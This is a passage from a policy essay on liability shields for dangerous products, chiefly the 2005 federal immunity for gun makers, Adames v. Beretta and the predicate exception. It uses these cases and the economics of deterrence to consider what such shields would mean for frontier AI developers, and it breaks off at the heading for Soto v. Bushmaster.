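# Liability shields for dangerous products and what they suggest for frontier AI developers

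## How lawsuits are meant to change what a manufacturer spends on safety

A liability shield is a statute that bars, caps, delays or sets conditions on lawsuits against a class of companies. The US Congress has shielded gun makers, vaccine manufacturers, builders of small aircraft, nuclear plant operators and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines. State workers' compensation laws shield most employers from lawsuits by injured staff. Each of these laws is an exception to tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury.

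Tort law compensates victims, and it also gives companies a financial motive to make their products safer, because they expect to pay for the harm those products do. A liability shield weakens or removes that motive. How much a shield weakens it is now a practical question for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because these models are open to catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate mass killing or damage in the billions of dollars. Most of the evidence on this question comes from older industries.

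### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff who sues a manufacturer for negligence must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that courts award damages for that kind of injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, including people who never signed a contract or bought anything. In deciding whether a company breached its duty, courts give great weight to whether it violated a safety statute or departed from industry custom. Complying with regulations usually does not clear a company by itself.

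A design-defect suit focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. A design defect is a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. The plaintiff must therefore propose such a design, show that its cost was reasonable, and show that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the example of a lawnmower without a shield to stop the blades from throwing stones. Because every mower in the line has the same design, one verdict against the maker invites claims over all of them.

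Lawyers often describe product liability as strict, meaning that a company is liable for harm whether or not it was careless. In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) consider the label misleading, because the plaintiff must still show that the product was substandard. In practice, asking whether a better design was available at a reasonable price comes close to asking whether the company took reasonable care.

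### When someone else does the harm

Both kinds of suit are harder to win when a third person's actions come between the product and the injury. Foreseeable misuse is wrong use that a maker could have expected and may have to guard against. For example, people stand on chairs to reach shelves, and a chair maker has to take that into account. A superseding cause is a later act, often a crime, that a court treats as breaking the causal link between the maker's conduct and the harm.

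Suppose a stranger opens bottles of a painkiller in a shop and adds poison. The manufacturer will argue that the poisoner killed the victims. Their families will answer that a sealed cap would have reduced the danger of tampering. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly decide such cases by asking whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. If not, the claim fails. If so, a jury decides whether the manufacturer did enough to prevent it.

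Judges have considerable latitude in deciding what was foreseeable, though. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to hold the defendant liable, and that some courts have rejected suits against gun makers even where the misuse was foreseeable, partly for policy reasons. Courts in different states can reach different answers on the same facts. A plaintiff who proves foreseeability must still prove that the missing safeguard would have stopped the particular criminal in her case.

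A finding of superseding cause helps a manufacturer much more if the judge makes it at the outset, because the case then ends before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over internal documents. An early ruling protects the company much as a statutory liability shield would, although the company cannot count on such a ruling.

### The standard economic model

Economists describe the manufacturer's decision with a short formula. In the version in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* is the harm if the accident happens. The best level of spending for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that must always pay *h* after an accident has the same expected total cost, so it picks the same level of spending.

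A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5% reduces expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million. The safeguard is worth buying, and a maker that pays for all the harm will buy it. But if the maker has only a 20% chance of being held liable when the disaster happens, or has only $2 billion to lose, the safeguard reduces its expected losses by just $10 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs.

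| Maker | Expected yearly payments without the safeguard | Expected yearly payments with it | Saving | Buys it for $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Has a 20% chance of being held liable | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Has only $2 billion to lose | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |

The safeguard starts to pay for itself when the chance of liability reaches 40%, or when the maker has $4 billion at stake.

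The last two makers behave alike for different reasons. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who never come before a court from those who do but cannot pay. In principle, a court could correct for a 20% chance of liability by multiplying damages by five, but higher damages will not deter a company that is already bankrupt.

A company in that position is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages, so the most it can lose in a lawsuit is its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may also build a plant it would not have built if it had to pay for all the losses. Dari Mattiacci (2003) adds that the effect on care depends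 largely on the kind of precaution available. A safeguard might leave the chance of disaster at 1% but halve the damage to $5 billion. Society would gain $50 million a year, as before, but the maker with $2 billion would gain nothing because it loses everything either way.

The figures in the table assume strict liability, under which the maker pays even if it has bought the safeguard. Negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a careful company pays no damages. If courts treat the safeguard as the standard of reasonable care, the maker with $2 billion compares $20 million for the safeguard with $20 million in expected losses without it, and is indifferent. The asset threshold therefore drops from $4 billion to $2 billion. Shavell proved in 1986 that, in general, companies begin to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. The advantage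 shrinks if a jury might find a careful company negligent anyway, and it covers only precautions that a court can observe and judge. Negligence also does little to limit how much of a dangerous activity a company undertakes, since a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

### Five kinds of shield

Each kind of shield changes a different part of this calculation.

A ban on lawsuits reduces the chance of liability to nearly zero. The leading example is the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA), which covers gun makers and sellers. Under a complete ban, the maker in the example saves nothing by buying the safeguard. Any remaining legal pressure comes from the statute's exceptions.

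A time limit bars suits once a product reaches a certain age. Congress set the limit for small aircraft at 18 years in the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. A manufacturer designing a new aeroplane still faces 18 years of possible claims, so the limit probably weakens its incentive to repair old designs more than its incentive to make new ones safe.

An exclusive compensation fund pays victims without proof of fault and removes all or most of their right to sue. Workers' compensation is the oldest large example, and Congress created a fund for childhood vaccines in 1986. The effect on a company's incentive to prevent injuries depends on how the fund is financed. If a company's contributions rise with the injuries its own products cause, it still saves money by preventing them. If every company pays the same levy per unit, making a product safer doesn't reduce the levy.

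A cap limits the total a company can owe. Dari Mattiacci treats a legal cap and a shortage of assets as having the same effect on incentives. A company worth $100 billion with a $2 billion cap belongs in the last row of the table.

A safe harbour protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions, such as compliance with a government standard. It resembles a negligence rule whose standard is set in advance. If the $20 million safeguard is among the conditions, a company that would otherwise pay for all harm will spend the $20 million to avoid $100 million in expected damages. It then has no legal reason to buy safeguards that the drafters left out or that nobody had yet invented. Whether a safe harbour raises or lowers safety therefore depends almost entirely on its conditions.

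Legislatures can also make liability less likely without barring lawsuits altogether. *Removing Torts* (Grey, 2025) lists several ways to do this, including stricter requirements for the opening complaint, a higher standard of proof, and a requirement to show something worse than negligence, often recklessness. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and it is harder to prove than negligence. A federal shield works through preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law, including the state law under which most injured people sue.

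### Do lawsuits add anything to markets and regulators?

The model leaves out customers and regulators, who can both punish a manufacturer for a dangerous product without a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell base their case against much of product liability on these two pressures. Buyers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, and agencies set standards for cars, drugs, aircraft and household goods. Lawsuits improve safety only by what they add to this. Carmakers were fitting electronic stability control, which prevents skids, before any rule required it, because buyers wanted it, so a lawsuit could have added little. Lawsuits could add more in the case of the lawnmower shield, because buyers and regulators may both fail to realise what it is worth.

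Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for each dollar that victims receive. Those expenses raise prices and deter some people from buying products that would have benefited them. Polinsky and Shavell also review studies of small aircraft, cars and the diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine, covering years when litigation grew steeply, and find no measurable gain in safety from the extra suits. They conclude that liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, which customers and regulators watch most closely.

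Goldberg and Zipursky reply that these studies are all attempts to measure what happened when courts moved from negligence to the stricter, defect-based rules of the 1960s and 1970s, and that none examines what would happen if injured customers could not sue at all. They also doubt that the other pressures would stay effective without lawsuits. Reporters and regulators often learn of a danger from a lawsuit, and an agency that expects a later trial to expose its laxity has a reason to be diligent. Markets can also be slow to respond, as when defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. And if lawsuits and regulation did duplicate each other, that would be as good a reason to cut back regulation as to cut back lawsuits.

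Their other objection is that economists who count accident rates and legal fees leave out accountability. A customer can avoid a bad product and an agency can fine its maker, but only a lawsuit lets the injured person call the company to answer for the injury. This may be a good reason to keep tort law, but it doesn't help predict what a company will spend on safety.

Both sides use the same research on cars. John Graham studied five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, and concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements that followed. Polinsky and Shavell stress that finding, while Goldberg and Zipursky stress his conclusion that liability usually contributed to the improvements and sometimes brought them sooner. The two findings are compatible, because lawsuits that bring a fix five years sooner can save lives even if the fix would eventually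 have come without them.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) replied in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that their critics had misstated their position, which was to judge liability product by product, not to end it for all widely sold products. They also pointed out that Goldberg and Zipursky had ignored legal costs and had cited no study in which product liability reduced accident rates. The last point is fair, and it leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. Goldberg and Zipursky did cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms ranked liability above regulation and reputation as an influence on design, although the executives found its signals hard to interpret. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that if courts are harsher on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones, liability may discourage new products that are safer than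 the old.

The sceptics' argument favours liability when the victims are strangers to the company, which matters a good deal for mass harm. Polinsky and Shavell doubt the value of liability only for injuries to customers. A company cannot lose the business of strangers, because it never had it. A pizza parlour loses trade if its food poisons diners, but probably not if its vans hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. People who die in a shooting, a bombing or a reactor accident are mostly strangers to the manufacturer, while the passengers of a small plane and children who receive a vaccine are much closer to customers. A liability shield should therefore do the most damage to safety where the victims are strangers and the regulator is weak.

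### What a shield removes besides damages

Lawsuits put pressure on manufacturers through exposure as well as damages. Grey lists the exposure of substandard conduct among the things that immunity puts at risk. This exposure happens mainly through discovery, when a plaintiff's lawyer can demand test results, internal warnings and any memo in which the company priced a safeguard and rejected it. An executive who expects strangers to read that memo one day has a reason to decide differently. A cap on damages leaves discovery intact, but a ban that ends a case at the outset prevents it, and a fund that pays regardless of fault makes the company's files largely unnecessary.

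Settlements matter too, because most viable claims end in one. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the prospect of long litigation and a settlement can strongly influence a company's behavior, even though long litigation also delays clear rulings. A settlement can also include promises that a jury could not easily order, such as a change in marketing or an outside monitor, but a company that cannot be sued has no reason to negotiate them.

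Insurers also put pressure on manufacturers, though less visibly. A company that fears lawsuits buys liability cover, which puts the insurer's own money at risk. In Shavell's 1986 model, insurers that can observe a company's precautions tie the premium to them, and the insured company takes the efficient level of care. Insurers can easily check safety devices but not the quality of staff training, and where they cannot observe care, insurance weakens the incentive to take it. The market also fails to reach the companies that most need watching. In the running example, a maker with $2 billion that insured the whole $10 billion loss would spend four-fifths of its premium on losses it would never have borne, so it may well not insure. A ban on suits removes the reason to buy liability cover.

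### What would count as evidence

Product design, the maker's spending on safety, lawsuit outcomes and injuries can all show whether a shield changed anything. Design changes are the most useful evidence when their dates are known, because researchers can check whether a change followed a lawsuit, a new rule or a fall in sales. Safety spending is closest to what the model predicts, but companies rarely publish it. Much of what outsiders know about it came from discovery in lawsuits, so a strong shield keeps some of the evidence of its own effect from becoming public. Lawsuit outcomes show how far the shield protects the company's money, but not whether anyone is safer.

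Injuries are the outcome people care about, but it is hard to tell from injury rates whether lawsuits have made products safer. The economist George Priest found no effect of rising litigation on accident rates in the 1970s and 1980s, but the statistics covered broad categories, including many accidents that had nothing to do with defective products, so they could have hidden a modest improvement. Rare disasters are even harder to learn from. If a safeguard cuts the yearly risk of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of going 30 years without one rises from about 74% to about 86%, so 30 years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of whether the maker had bought the safeguard.

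The effect of lawsuits is hard to separate from that of regulation because a scandal often produces headlines, suits and new rules within a few years. After the Pinto's fuel tank fires, Ford faced all three, and it changed the tank partly by choice and partly to meet a stricter federal standard. Daniel Kessler and Daniel Rubinfeld, who reviewed the research on civil justice in 2007, called the studies of accident rates only suggestive for this reason. The same problem arises when a legislature passes a liability shield together with new safety duties, because either could explain a later fall in injuries. The most informative comparisons are between shielded and unshielded products under the same regulator, such as aircraft before and after they reach 18 years of age, when the shield begins to apply.

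## The 2005 federal immunity for gun makers

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors. It accused them of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety, and wanted them to pay the extra costs that gun crime imposed on its police, fire department and public hospital. Its complaint was about marketing and trafficking. *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that New Orleans, which had already sued, objected instead to the design of the guns, because manufacturers had left out technology that would stop anyone but the registered owner from firing them. Other cities, including Atlanta and Detroit, also sued.

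Judges mostly sided with gun makers. The House Judiciary Committee's report *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005) lists 13 cases in which courts had refused to hold them liable to individual shooting victims. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Chicago's suit in November 2004, according to JURIST's *Illinois Supreme Court dismisses gunmaker lawsuits* (2004). But an Ohio court revived Cincinnati's suit in 2002. The next year a federal court in New York found after a trial that the industry had created a public nuisance, although it dismissed the case because the plaintiff, the civil rights organisation NAACP, had no standing to sue.

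### The Smith and Wesson agreement

The suits had their largest effect on gun design before any city had won. On 17 March 2000 Smith & Wesson, the largest American handgun maker, signed an agreement with the federal government and several cities and states. The governments promised to drop the company from their pending suits and to file no similar ones. The federal housing department (HUD) and the Treasury negotiated the deal, and HUD listed the company's commitments in *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*.

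Smith and Wesson agreed to supply an external lock with every gun within 60 days and to build a lock into every gun within 24 months. It also agreed to spend 2% of its yearly firearms revenue on technology that lets only an authorised user fire a gun, and to include it in all new models within 36 months. Within a year, every pistol would have an indicator showing whether it was loaded, and customers could choose to have a magazine disconnect, which stops the pistol from firing when its magazine is out.

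The company also promised to sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. Those dealers could not sell at a gun show unless every sale there followed a background check. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home but had to wait 14 days for the rest. If police traced a disproportionate number of crime guns to one dealer, the company had to act and might have to stop supplying that dealer. A five-member commission, with one member chosen by the manufacturers, would oversee the agreement, and the governments could enforce it in court.

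The 2% promise is a rare case of litigation producing a stated figure for safety spending. On the $124 million in sales that the company expected for fiscal 2005, it would have come to about $2.5 million a year. Some of the other promises cost the company little. The Violence Policy Center, which favours gun control and called the settlement a sham, pointed out in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* that Smith and Wesson already supplied trigger locks with all its handguns and was working on user-recognition technology.

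Gun owners thought the company had given away far too much. In the trade magazine *Small Arms Review*, Robert Hausman described an angry response from other manufacturers, gun-rights groups and buyers, and estimated that the agreement affected about 22,000 retailers. The National Rifle Association (NRA, 2000) called the agreement "a futile act of craven self-interest". Many customers and dealers boycotted the company. In May 2001 its parent company sold it to an Arizona firm, Saf-T-Hammer. The new Bush administration abandoned the agreement before the deadline for user-recognition technology.

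Economists who doubt the value of product liability expect customers to reward safer products. Here customers boycotted a manufacturer that had promised safer guns, and its competitors could gain by refusing to do the same. But the boycott is weak evidence that buyers disliked the safety features, since many objected to the dealer rules or to any deal with the Clinton administration.

### The debate in Congress

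Supporters of a federal shield failed twice before they succeeded in 2005. House leaders withdrew a bill in October 2002, while two snipers were killing people around Washington. In 2004 the Senate voted down its own version after a majority added gun-control measures to it.

James Sensenbrenner, who led the law's supporters in the House debate, warned that one abusive suit in a single county "could destroy a national industry", according to the Congressional Record's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005). He quoted a plaintiffs' lawyer as saying that legal fees alone would be enough to bankrupt gun makers. He also said that soldiers and police depended on American manufacturers, and that the plaintiffs were asking judges for restrictions that legislatures had refused to pass.

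Opponents denied there was a crisis. In his *Floor Statement on the Need for Gun Control*, Senator Jack Reed (2005) said that plaintiffs had filed 57 suits against the gun industry between 1993 and 2003, out of an estimated 10 million tort suits. Smith and Wesson had told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it spent $4,535 defending product and city suits in nine months, after insurance payments. It spent more than $4.1 million on advertising in the same period. Sturm, Ruger, another large gun maker, told the commission that litigation was unlikely to have a material effect on its finances. Reed also noted that the industry's estimate of its litigation costs had risen from $100 million to $200 million in less than two years, without published data to support it.

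These figures do not fully rebut Sensenbrenner's argument. A count of past suits is little guide to the size of the largest possible verdict, and Smith and Wesson's figure leaves out whatever its insurers paid. A large city's claim for years of policing and hospital care could plausibly have exceeded everything a company with $124 million in sales owned. Such a company would be judgment-proof, but fear of bankruptcy could still push it to settle, as Smith and Wesson had done. However, in *Special Topic*, Everytown Law, a gun-control group's litigation arm, found no evidence that any gun company had filed for bankruptcy because of the pending suits. The House committee's own report also lists many failed suits, which makes ruin look unlikely.

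Opponents of the bill had better evidence that lawsuits could change business practices. After the sniper attacks, victims' families sued Bull's Eye Shooter Supply, the shop from which the snipers' rifle had disappeared, and Bushmaster, which made the rifle. They settled for $2.5 million, and Bushmaster agreed to inform its dealers about safer sales practices, which Reed said it had never done before. In another case, two New Jersey police officers won a $1 million settlement from a West Virginia dealer who had sold 12 handguns at once to someone buying for a trafficker. That dealer and two nearby pawnshops then stopped selling handguns in large batches. Both settlements changed how guns were sold rather than how they were designed. Sensenbrenner also maintained that the bill would have allowed the suit against Bull's Eye because the shop had broken federal record-keeping rules.

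The Senate passed the bill 65 to 31 in July 2005, according to *Roll Call Vote On Final Passage Of S. 397* (2005) from NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm. The House passed it 283 to 144 in October, which the group celebrated in *Historic Victory for NRA* (2005). President George W. Bush signed PLCAA into law on 26 October.

### What the Act bars

PLCAA prohibits what it calls a "qualified civil liability action" in any federal or state court. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, has several parts:

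- The defendant is a licensed manufacturer or seller of guns or ammunition, or a trade association for the industry.
- The product is a gun, ammunition or a component that has crossed state or national borders in trade.
- The plaintiff wants damages, a court order, a fine or almost any other remedy. The plaintiff can be a person, a company or a government, so the definition covers cities.
- The harm results from "criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product by the plaintiff or someone else. Unlawful misuse includes any conduct that breaks a law or regulation on the use of the product.

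A case that fits this description cannot go ahead unless it also fits one of six exceptions. The Act also required courts to immediately dismiss any pending cases that it barred.

| Suit that the Act still allows | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Against a person convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime | Only someone directly harmed by that crime can sue |
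| For negligent entrustment (supplying a gun to a person who is likely to misuse it, when the seller knows or should know this) or negligence per se (carelessness that consists of breaking a safety law) | Applies to sellers; the exception does not mention manufacturers |
| For knowingly violating a law on the sale or marketing of guns | The violation must be a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough to count in law |
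| For breach of contract or warranty | Must concern the purchase of the product |
| For a defect in design or manufacture | Fails if the gun went off because of a "volitional act" that was also a crime |
| To enforce federal gun laws | Only the US Attorney General can bring it |

Much of the later litigation has concerned the exception for violations of sales laws. Levin and Lytton argue in *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity* that PLCAA, properly read, bars claims based on judge-made law but leaves state legislatures free to create claims by statute.

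None of the exceptions covers a manufacturer that was merely careless. The exceptions also don't create a new right to sue, so a plaintiff who fits one must still prove a case under other law. Another clause protects the rights of people under 17, but only in suits that already fit one of the first five exceptions, so it appears to add little.

The design-defect exception most directly affects safeguards against misuse. PLCAA settles in advance the usual dispute over whether a crime was a superseding cause. If a volitional criminal act caused the gun to fire, courts must treat that act as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury, even if the crime was foreseeable and a different design could have cheaply prevented the injury. A manufacturer therefore still has a legal reason to make a gun that does not fire when dropped, but much less reason to make one that a thief or a child cannot fire.

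### The amendments on gross negligence and children

Senator Carl Levin proposed an amendment that would have allowed a suit against any company whose "gross negligence or reckless conduct" was a proximate cause of death or injury (*Text of Amendments*, Congressional Record, 2005). He took his definition of gross negligence from the federal law that shields food donors but leaves them liable for gross negligence.

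Levin said that Congress should not protect companies from their own reckless conduct, according to Fox News in *Senate Protects Gunmakers From Lawsuits*. Senator John Cornyn replied that the lawsuits were meant to drive gun manufacturers out of business. The Senate set Levin's amendment aside by 62 votes to 37 (NRA-ILA, *Roll Call Vote On Levin Amendment To S. 397*, 2005). PLCAA therefore protects even a reckless manufacturer from suits over criminal misuse, unless an exception applies. Levin's amendment would have kept a deterrent against recklessness while still blocking suits over ordinary carelessness.

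The next day senators rejected an amendment by Frank Lautenberg that would have exempted all suits over the injury or death of a person under 17 from the immunity. NRA-ILA's *Roll Call Vote On The Lautenberg Amendment to S. 397* (2005) lists the vote as 35 to 64.

The law also added one safety duty. Senator Herb Kohl's amendment, which passed by 70 to 30 according to NRA-ILA's *Today's Update On S. 397* (2005), made it illegal to sell a handgun to the public without a lock or secure storage device. A seller that breaks the rule can lose its licence or pay up to $2,500. The rule does not require buyers to use the device or manufacturers to change the gun.

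Members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal all or part of PLCAA in every Congress since 2013. A discussion draft in the U.S. Senate, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would instead widen the immunity and, like the 2005 law, require courts to dismiss pending cases.

### Adames v. Beretta

On 5 May 2001, 13-year-old Billy Swan, who was home alone against his parents' rules, found his father's Beretta 92FS pistol in their bedroom closet. Later that day, while playing with his friend Josh Adames, he took out the magazine, pointed the pistol and pulled the trigger. He thought removing the magazine had unloaded the gun, but a round left in the chamber killed Josh. Josh's parents sued Beretta over the pistol's design and warnings.

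A magazine disconnect, which stops a pistol from firing when its magazine is removed, would have prevented the death in *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009), as Beretta's witnesses agreed. According to the Illinois Supreme Court's opinion, an inventor had devised the disconnect in 1910, and an expert for the family counted more than 300 handgun models that had one. Beretta had fitted it to pistols for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and New York City's correctional department. It added at most $10 to the price of a $500 gun, but Beretta left it off the standard model because there was no market demand for it. In a survey of 1,200 people, about a third either thought that a pistol could not fire without its magazine or did not know whether it could.

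Beretta also had a safety argument for leaving the device off. Its witnesses testified that most police agencies did not want it, because an officer who accidentally released the magazine during a fight would have a pistol that could not fire. A jury would have had to weigh that risk against the risk to children and other inexperienced users.

The case never reached a jury, but PLCAA was only part of the reason. The trial court ruled for Beretta two months before PLCAA became law. An appeals court agreed that the pistol was not defectively designed, but thought a jury should decide whether Beretta had given adequate warnings. The warning claim was the only one left against Beretta when the case reached the Illinois Supreme Court, which held that PLCAA barred it.

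The court first found that the suit fit the Act's definition of a barred suit. A juvenile court had found that Billy, who was 13, committed involuntary manslaughter and reckless discharge of a firearm, so the shooting counted as criminal misuse even though he had not meant to fire a bullet and had no adult criminal conviction. The only exception in dispute was the one for design defects. The court held that Billy's act was volitional because he had chosen to point the gun and pull the trigger, even though he did not intend the result. Under the Act, he was therefore the sole legal cause of the death, and Beretta's warnings no longer mattered. The same reasoning would have defeated the claim about the missing disconnect.

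Lautenberg's amendment would have let the suit continue, because Josh was under 17. Kohl's lock requirement would probably have changed nothing, because Billy's father already had a lockbox, and the court assumed for the appeal that he had left it unlocked.

The US Supreme Court refused to hear the family's appeal in December 2009, as Insurance Journal (2009) reported. The Giffords Law Center had supported the appeal in its *Adames v. Beretta Amicus Brief*, arguing that Congress had eliminated a right to sue under state law and put nothing in its place. Other courts have also upheld the shield. In 2025 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled unanimously that PLCAA was constitutional and barred the suit in *Gustafson v. Springfield*, according to the industry's trade association, the NSSF (2025).

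As a rough calculation, suppose a manufacturer expects to pay $5 million for each death that the disconnect would have prevented. At $10 a pistol, fitting the disconnect saves money if it prevents more than one death for every 500,000 pistols sold. If the manufacturer expects to pay nothing because the person who pulls the trigger will usually have committed an offence, the disconnect saves it nothing, however many deaths it prevents. The incentive before 2005 was much weaker than the $5 million figure implies, since Illinois judges rejected the family's design claim under ordinary tort law.

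The case also shows that early dismissal can conceal evidence. Beretta's witnesses provided the evidence about the $10 cost and the lack of market demand, and the parties had completed discovery before PLCAA existed. If a judge applied the Act at the start of a similar case today, the case would probably end before anyone had to testify about such a decision.

### Who else can influence the design of a gun

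The Consumer Product Safety Commission sets federal safety standards for most household products and can order recalls, even when the manufacturer escapes a lawsuit. It has no authority over guns, so it cannot, for example, require a magazine disconnect on a pistol. In the 2005 debate, Reed objected that Congress was about to give legal immunity to an industry already exempt from federal product-safety rules.

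PLCAA's supporters answered in the Act itself, which describes guns as "heavily regulated". That is true of their sale. Federal law requires manufacturers and dealers to hold licences and keep records, and licensed dealers must arrange background checks. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms inspects them, and after the sniper attacks its inspector found 78 guns still missing from Bull's Eye. These rules mainly govern who gets a gun and whether the seller records the sale, and they do little to make a manufacturer consider what a child might do with a pistol already in the house.

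Lawsuits were the main outside pressure on gun makers to protect people like Josh Adames, and PLCAA removed most of it. State legislatures can still pass design rules, and large customers can ask for safety features, so the Center for Justice & Democracy, a group that opposes limits on lawsuits, overstated the case in 2005 when it said civil suits were the only way left to force gun makers to change their behaviour. Beretta, for example, supplied the disconnect to agencies that ordered it. But customers choose features for their own needs, not to protect people like Adames, and most American police agencies wanted a pistol without a disconnect.

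### What happened after 2005

Gun production rose steeply after the Act. Giffords, a gun-control organisation, reports in *How 20 Years of Gun Industry Immunity Has Made Gun Crime Worse* that American manufacturers made about 3.2 million guns in 2005 and 13.8 million in 2021. Smith and Wesson's revenue grew from $125.8 million in 2005 to $535.8 million in 2024. These figures cannot show how much of the growth was due to the shield, because demand for guns also changed for many other reasons.

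The economist Mark Gius (2024), in *The Impact of the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, tried to isolate the law's effect on gun sales. No data exist on gun sales by state, so he used yearly federal background checks in all 50 states from 1999 to 2016 as a substitute. He controlled for income, unemployment, education, hunting licences, the president's party and several other factors. He estimated that the law was associated with about 41 more checks a year per 1,000 people. Handgun checks accounted for all of the increase, while the change for rifles and shotguns was small and statistically insignificant.

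If the estimate were right, it would fit the standard theory that a shielded company has a reason to sell more, perhaps by lowering prices or marketing more aggressively. Gius could not say which had happened.

The study's design makes its estimate hard to trust. PLCAA took effect in every state at once, so there were no unshielded states to compare. Gius's equation also gives each year its own effect, and no calculation can separate those yearly effects from the effect of a nationwide law. Other national changes could therefore account for the result. An earlier study he cites found that Barack Obama's election in 2008 raised gun sales by 25%, as buyers feared new restrictions. The estimate also exceeds the total rise it is meant to help explain. Based on Gius's totals and census population figures, checks rose from about 30 per 1,000 people a year before the Act to about 55 afterwards.

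His outcome measure is also imprecise. A buyer can purchase several guns after one check, or none, and some states run checks for permits. Judging by his averages, he seems to have counted handgun checks by subtracting long-gun checks from the total. If so, the handgun count includes some checks unrelated to buying a handgun. The Congressional Research Service describes his finding as an increase in handgun production and sales, but he measured neither directly. He suggests that PLCAA may also have increased homicides and suicides, but he did not test this.

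No published study appears to measure what gun makers spent on safety before and after 2005, or to test whether the Act changed safety features, safety patents or accidental shootings. Most gun makers are privately held, and the Act has closed off much of the discovery that might have revealed their spending. Safety features would be easier to study, because catalogues and manuals list them. A researcher could count how many new pistol models had a magazine disconnect or a loaded-chamber indicator before and after the Act, and compare states with and without their own design rules.

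## Lawsuits that got past the gun makers' immunity

Lawyers call PLCAA's exception for knowing violations of sales laws the predicate exception because the suit depends on an underlying, or predicate, violation. The violated statute must be "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. Most courts have held that one qualifying violation lets the whole case proceed, including ordinary negligence claims, according to Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers. A few courts, including Alaska's highest, examine each claim separately.

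*Chiapperini v. Gander Mountain* shows how the exception works. On Christmas Eve 2012, a convicted felon ambushed firefighters answering an emergency call. Someone else had bought his rifle at a Gander Mountain shop in a straw purchase. The plaintiffs alleged that the shop had falsified federal sales records, and a New York judge let their negligence claim go ahead.

### Which laws count

A shop that falsifies a federal gun record has clearly broken a law on gun sales. Cases are harder when they involve laws that don't mention guns. In *City of New York v. Beretta*, the city accused manufacturers, distributors and shops of knowing that their guns were reaching the illegal market and choosing not to adopt safeguards. The city relied on the state's criminal nuisance statute, which punishes anyone who knowingly or recklessly creates a condition that endangers a considerable number of people.

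The city argued that a statute is "applicable" to gun sales if a court can apply it to them. The companies replied that only statutes expressly regulating guns should count. The city's reading would have let in so many general laws that PLCAA would have barred very little, while the companies' reading added a limit that Congress did not write. In 2008 the federal appeals court for New York rejected both readings. It counted statutes that expressly regulate guns, that courts have already applied to gun sales and marketing, or that clearly implicate gun sales. The nuisance statute did none of these, so the city lost.

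Other courts have had to draw the same line, as the Congressional Research Service and Everytown Law describe.

| Case | Law the plaintiffs relied on | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Smith & Wesson v. City of Gary* (2007) | Indiana's public nuisance statute | Yes |
| *District of Columbia v. Beretta* (2008) | A local law making assault-weapon manufacturers strictly liable | No |
| *Ileto v. Glock* (2009) | California's general rules on negligence and nuisance, which the state has written into statute | No |
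| *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012) | The federal Gun Control Act | Yes |
| *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019) | Connecticut's law against unfair trade practices | Yes |
| *Prescott v. Slide Fire* (2019) | Nevada's law against deceptive trade practices | Yes |

Apart from the Indiana case, the plaintiffs who succeeded relied on laws about how companies sell things. In *Williams*, for instance, a dealer sold a trafficker 87 handguns in one transaction, including the one later used to shoot a student. The District of Columbia's law failed because it set no rule of conduct for manufacturers to break. On that reasoning, a legislature that wants to get around PLCAA has to set rules for gun makers' conduct, not just make them pay for shootings.

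### Soto v. Bushmaster

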